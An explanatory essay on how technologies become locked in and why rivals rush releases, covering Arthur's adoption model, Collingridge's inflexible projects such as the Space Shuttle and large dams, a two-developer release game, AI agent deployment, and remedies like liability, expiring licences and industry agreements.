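A growing company can spread its fixed costs over more customers. Suppose a program costs €100 million to develop and €1 per customer to supply. The average cost per customer is €101 with one million customers, but only €11 with ten million. The larger company can make a profit at a price that would make the smaller one lose money.

Many technologies also improve with use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of flying them. A company with more users hears about more faults, corrects them and attracts still more users.

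Network effects make a product more useful to each person as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* explains, for example, that a railway benefits more from a track gauge if more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge.

Sunk capital is money that a company has spent and can't get back. Once a company has built a data centre, leaving it idle saves little, so the company wants customers as soon as possible. If it withdrew the product that runs there, it would have the same debts and less income.

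### How an early lead becomes lock-in

Arthur's model shows how such advantages can determine which technology a market adopts before anyone knows which is better. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half (type R) initially prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, but both types get more from a technology if more people have already bought it. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it.

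| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| S buyer | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

Here *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, *r* and *s* are what each earlier buyer adds, and the other symbols are the values at the start. An S buyer gives up B for A when A's lead is large enough:

*n*A − *n*B > (*b*S − *a*S) / *s*

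In the same way, an R buyer gives up A when B's lead is greater than (*a*R − *b*R) / *r*.

Suppose both types start out valuing their favourite at 4 more than the alternative, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The threshold is then 4 / 0.5 = 8. While neither technology is more than 8 ahead, R buyers choose A, S buyers choose B, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once one technology is 9 ahead, everybody chooses it and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this threshold an absorbing barrier. On average, one of the technologies reaches it after 81 buyers.

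| A's lead | Probability that A takes the whole market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 9 | 100% |

Three extra buyers therefore raise A's chance of taking the market from 50% to 67% if they come at the start, but make no difference after lock-in. In Arthur's model nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A company that did own one would have good reason to give it away to early customers, or to launch it before finishing the tests.

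In the model, correction also becomes more expensive with delay. When A is 9 ahead, an S buyer prefers it by only 0.5 (9 × 0.5 − 4), so a government could win S buyers back to B with a subsidy of just over 0.5. After another 100 buyers, A is 109 ahead, and the subsidy would have to exceed 50.5. Arthur (1989) warns in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that a small subsidy will not revive the excluded technology, while one large enough to work may drive out the dominant one instead. He adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

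The technology that wins a market may not be the better one. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and large manufacturers switched to them. A NASA study from 1970 concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Claims that the better technology lost are hard to prove, because nobody knows how good steam cars would have become with equal investment. Arthur's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is also disputed. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) argued that the evidence for a faster rival layout was weak. But lock-in makes correction harder even when the best technology wins, because its harmful effects may appear only after the market has settled on it.

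Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as it spreads, because suitable sites for dams become scarcer. In such cases, the model predicts that rival technologies will share the market. Rivals can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off.

### Why large projects are hard to correct

Arthur's buyers choose for themselves, one at a time, whereas Collingridge's *The Management of Scale* (1992) looks at technologies that a few large organisations choose for everyone. According to Conesa's *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization* (1998), Collingridge traced a technology's inflexibility to the four warning signs mentioned earlier. Each one makes mistakes slower or more expensive to correct.

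- Large units allow only a few trials, and each failure is expensive.
- With a long lead time, people learn how well a design works only after years of commitment to it.
- High capital intensity means that most of the money is gone before the technology starts working, so stopping saves little.
- Specialised infrastructure may be useless for anything else, so abandoning the technology means losing the infrastructure too.

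One of Collingridge's cases was NASA's Space Shuttle. Its planners expected it to be operational by 1977 and to fly 75 times a year by the end of that decade, according to Woods (2003). It first flew in 1981 and averaged about five flights a year through the shuttle Columbia's last mission in 2003, the programme's 113th flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that many of the promises behind the programme's approval could never have been kept. According to the Board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the Shuttle never met its original requirements for reliability, cost, turnaround, maintenance or safety.

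The forecast of frequent flights had helped justify the investment. Suppose the launch pads and staff cost $3 billion a year however often the Shuttle flew. At 75 flights a year, each flight's share would be $40 million, and at five it would be $600 million. NASA therefore had a strong reason to put as many payloads as possible on the Shuttle, which made the country more dependent on it. Conesa quotes Collingridge's similar warning in 1990 that a proposed space plane had "such large sunk costs that it will have to be used intensively".

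Computer systems can be inflexible too. In *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology*, Collingridge and Margetts (1994) applied the idea to the computerisation of Britain's social security system. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, the government estimated in 1982 that this would cost £720 million and save a net £1.16 billion over 20 years, but by 1993 a minister put the cost at £2.64 billion. Inflation and a different accounting period explain part of the increase, so the difference between the two cost figures is not the exact overrun.

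*Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) provides broader evidence from 245 large dams completed between 1934 and 2007. Construction took 8.6 years on average. The average cost overrun was 96%, although the median was only 27%. Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be 1.4 times its costs, so a 40% overrun would cancel the expected gain. Overruns reached that level for 47% of the dams, compared with 14% of the roads in a separate sample.

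It can be sensible to finish such a project even after it has turned out to be a mistake. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $1 billion and bring benefits of $1.4 billion. After spending the $1 billion, the builders discover that they need another $1 billion to finish. Finishing the dam would now lose $0.6 billion overall, but stopping would lose the full $1 billion already spent, because a half-built dam is worth nothing.

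Stopping earlier would avoid this trap, but organisations often miss the opportunity. The Yacyretá dam between Argentina and Paraguay took 38 years to complete. Ansar and colleagues quote a World Bank audit which found that the Bank, one of the lenders, had good reason to stop on several occasions before the main construction was too advanced.

Large projects can also create powerful supporters. Britain's high-rise public housing was another of Collingridge's cases. *Friends in high places* shows that policymakers knew about the problems of tower blocks early on, and that the blocks cost substantially more than other housing. Major contractors still lobbied for tower blocks because their expertise in high-rise construction helped them exclude local competitors.

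Conesa defends some centralised programmes. Designing the space plane's engine required expensive test facilities and basic scientific data that separate teams would have struggled to produce alone. This is a good argument for sharing research, but teams can do that without committing to one design. Low costs also don't always require large units. *Small Modular Infrastructure* finds that mass-producing many small units generally saves as much as building bigger ones.

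Technologies built in small units can still lock people in. For example, people can't easily leave a messaging app while their friends still use it.

### Two developers and the incentive to rush

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to launch competing products. Each can release its product in stages or rush to full scale. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B stages | B rushes |
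|---|---|---|
| A stages | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If two developers both release their products in stages, they share a market for products that work well. If both rush, they still share the market but spend more on promotion and on dealing with faults. If only one rushes, it gets most of the customers.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to rush a technology's release or stage it. If B stages, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by staging. If B rushes, A earns 4 by rushing and 2 by staging. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and earn 4, although both would have earned 6 by staging. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless and both sincerely wish everybody would slow down. The figures leave out any harm to the public.

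Suppose a developer that rushes expects to pay 3 in compensation for the harm it causes. If its rival stages, rushing earns 5 instead of 8, less than the 6 from staging. If its rival rushes, rushing earns 1 instead of 4, less than the 2 from staging. Both developers therefore stage. The threat of compensation raises each one's profit from 4 to 6, though neither has to pay any.

Any expected cost above 2 would have this effect, but the threat has to be credible. If a rushed launch causes serious harm 10% of the time, and victims can prove their case half the time, the developer pays in 5% of rushed launches. Compensation would then have to exceed 40 to outweigh the gain of 2 from rushing. A company that could pay only 20 before going bankrupt would expect to lose 1, so it would still rush.

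Liability also has to apply to every serious competitor. If A is liable and B is not, B still rushes. A then has to choose between 1 and 2, so it stages and loses most of the market. A would have good reason to lobby against the rule or move to a country without one.

Competition can also reduce the number of alternatives. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern that rivals may put all their effort into improving the same technology. If that technology turns out to be harmful, none of them has a replacement ready.

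### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid deployment point out that people can suffer or die while a useful technology waits for approval. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He would deal with most problems as they arise, through liability, consumer protection law, competition and people's ability to adapt.

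In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society that forbids every trial that might go wrong also prevents discoveries that would make people safer. He compared this to jogging, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during a run but lowers it overall. Where nobody can predict the dangers, he preferred "resilience", a general ability to recover from surprises, to "anticipation", which means preventing particular dangers in advance. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

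Wildavsky was responding partly to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who had argued that trial and error is appropriate only if errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them immediately. Goodin argued that nuclear power did not meet these conditions.

Wildavsky's argument supports staged deployment more than it opposes it. If ten cities try different versions of a technology and one fails, the others can learn from the failure. Launching a single version worldwide is only one trial, and if it fails, no unaffected place is left to help with the recovery.

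Thierer argues mainly against requiring developers to get permission. A developer could still choose to release its technology in stages, and a court could still make a developer that rushed pay for the damage. But the argument applies to a regulator who demands proof of safety before every stage, because this could turn staging into a slow form of prohibition.

Another argument for speed is that developers learn the most from wide use, since a pilot can miss rare, slow and large-scale effects. This is a good reason not to keep a technology small forever, but it justifies skipping the early stages only if developers would learn very little from them, or if people could correct mistakes just as well at full scale.

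Network effects provide a stronger argument against staging itself. A messaging app with 1,000 users has 499,500 possible pairs of users, but one with 100 users has 4,950. A pilot with a tenth of the users therefore offers about a hundredth of the connections. With so few people to message, the users may leave, and the developer may wrongly conclude that nobody wants the app. Releasing it to one complete community reduces this problem, as when Facebook started in 2004 and grew from one university to the next.

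### The pace of AI deployment

Personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, have reached many people quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Not all of them will use it regularly, but a harm that affected one account holder in 10,000 would still affect about 1,000 people.

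Suppose a company instead admitted 10,000 people to such an agent, then 100,000, then a million, and watched each group for a month before admitting more. The agent would open to everyone three months later than with an immediate launch. That delay seems modest for a product that acts on people's behalf, but it is twice as long as Muse took to reach 10 million accounts. A rival that did not wait could sign up many of the potential users first, and they might then be reluctant to leave an agent that already had information about their contacts and habits.

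Companies can correct these agents more easily than most products because they can update the software for every user at once. It is harder to reverse what an agent has already done, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

The supply of computing power is also growing fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would more than triple during the sixteen months by which the EU postponed its requirements for AI in uses such as recruitment. Growth has slowed, however, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year.

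Data centres have several features that Collingridge warned about, including large units, high capital costs and dependence on special power supplies. But unlike a dam, a data centre can switch to different work, so its owner, who needs to keep it busy, does not have to keep running a product that turns out to be harmful.

### Remedies for competitive pressure

Asking developers to be responsible does not change the profits in the two-developer example, so neither gains a commercial reason to stage alone. An effective remedy has to make rushing less profitable or staging less costly.

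#### Liability and exit funds

Liability makes rushing less profitable and leaves developers to work out how to be careful. Critics fear that it also discourages useful innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when the costs were low or moderate, and with less only when they were very high.

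Liability does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying. Governments can instead require companies to set money aside in advance, through insurance, a bond or a fund for removing the technology. There is good evidence from Texas that this works. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a rule there that required oil and gas producers to provide financial security for cleaning up their wells. Some small producers left the industry, the largest kept producing as much as before, and environmental problems fell sharply.

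Money set aside to remove a technology is useful only if removal is technically possible. 4TU.Ethics' *The Innovation for the 21st Century is Exnovation* (2023) therefore proposes designing technologies so that people can remove them later. A regulator could require a removal plan and a fund based on the plan's estimated cost.

#### Licences and expiry dates

A conditional licence lets a developer begin deployment while it collects further evidence. If every competitor needs one, a developer that releases its technology in stages no longer loses customers to a rival that skips them.

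American medicines regulators gave this kind of approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on the condition that the manufacturer run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The regulators withdrew their approval as a result, but not until 2023.

If a licence expires automatically, delay hurts the developer, who therefore has a reason to produce the evidence sooner. The EU did something similar when it began reviewing about 1,000 existing pesticide ingredients in 1993. Companies had to support each ingredient with safety evidence or lose the right to sell it. By the end of the review in 2009, about a quarter had passed. Roughly two-thirds had left the market because companies withdrew them or did not submit complete evidence.

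The review shows that a deadline can remove products that nobody is willing to defend, including some that may have been safe but not profitable enough to justify the testing. Deadlines also become less effective if renewal is routine, as with the repeated extensions for keeping the remaining smallpox virus.

#### Interoperability

Interoperability means that products from different companies work together, so that users can communicate across them or switch between them. In Arthur's model, complete interoperability would let every buyer benefit from the total number of users, *n*A + *n*B, whichever technology they chose. An early lead would then give no advantage. R buyers would keep choosing A, S buyers would keep choosing B, and both technologies would survive.

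Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that American telephone companies cut prices for toll-free services after customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched companies. Easier switching evidently weakened the companies' hold on their customers. But it would not necessarily make companies launch more carefully, and it might even encourage people to adopt new products faster. A shared standard can also become locked in. The QWERTY layout became very hard to replace even though any manufacturer could use it.

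#### Agreements among competitors

If developers agreed to stage their releases, each would still gain 2 by rushing while the other kept its word. The agreement is more stable if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each would respond to a broken agreement by rushing in every later round. A developer then earns 6 each round by keeping the agreement, or 8 once and 4 in each later round by breaking it. Each does at least as well by keeping it if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Each must also be able to see whether the other has kept its word. Lock-in undermines such agreements because if one launch decides the market, there may be no next round.

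Biologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year. Most of these biologists depended on a few public funders, which could enforce the rules, while private companies often have more to gain by going ahead.

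The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded against larger commercial interests. Countries that joined it phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. This made staying outside expensive, much as liability makes rushing expensive in the two-developer example.

Agreements to go slower can also harm the public. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices and the timing of cleaner engine technology. If developers want to agree on when to launch, a public authority should check that the delay is for safety and that it ends once the safety problem is fixed.

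The main recent agreement among AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

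Outside auditors could make an agreement more stable by showing each company whether the others are keeping their promises. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may lose little except its reputation, and developers who have not signed can carry on as before. In the two-developer example, the damage to a company's reputation would have to lower its payoff by more than 2 before it had a reason to slow down.
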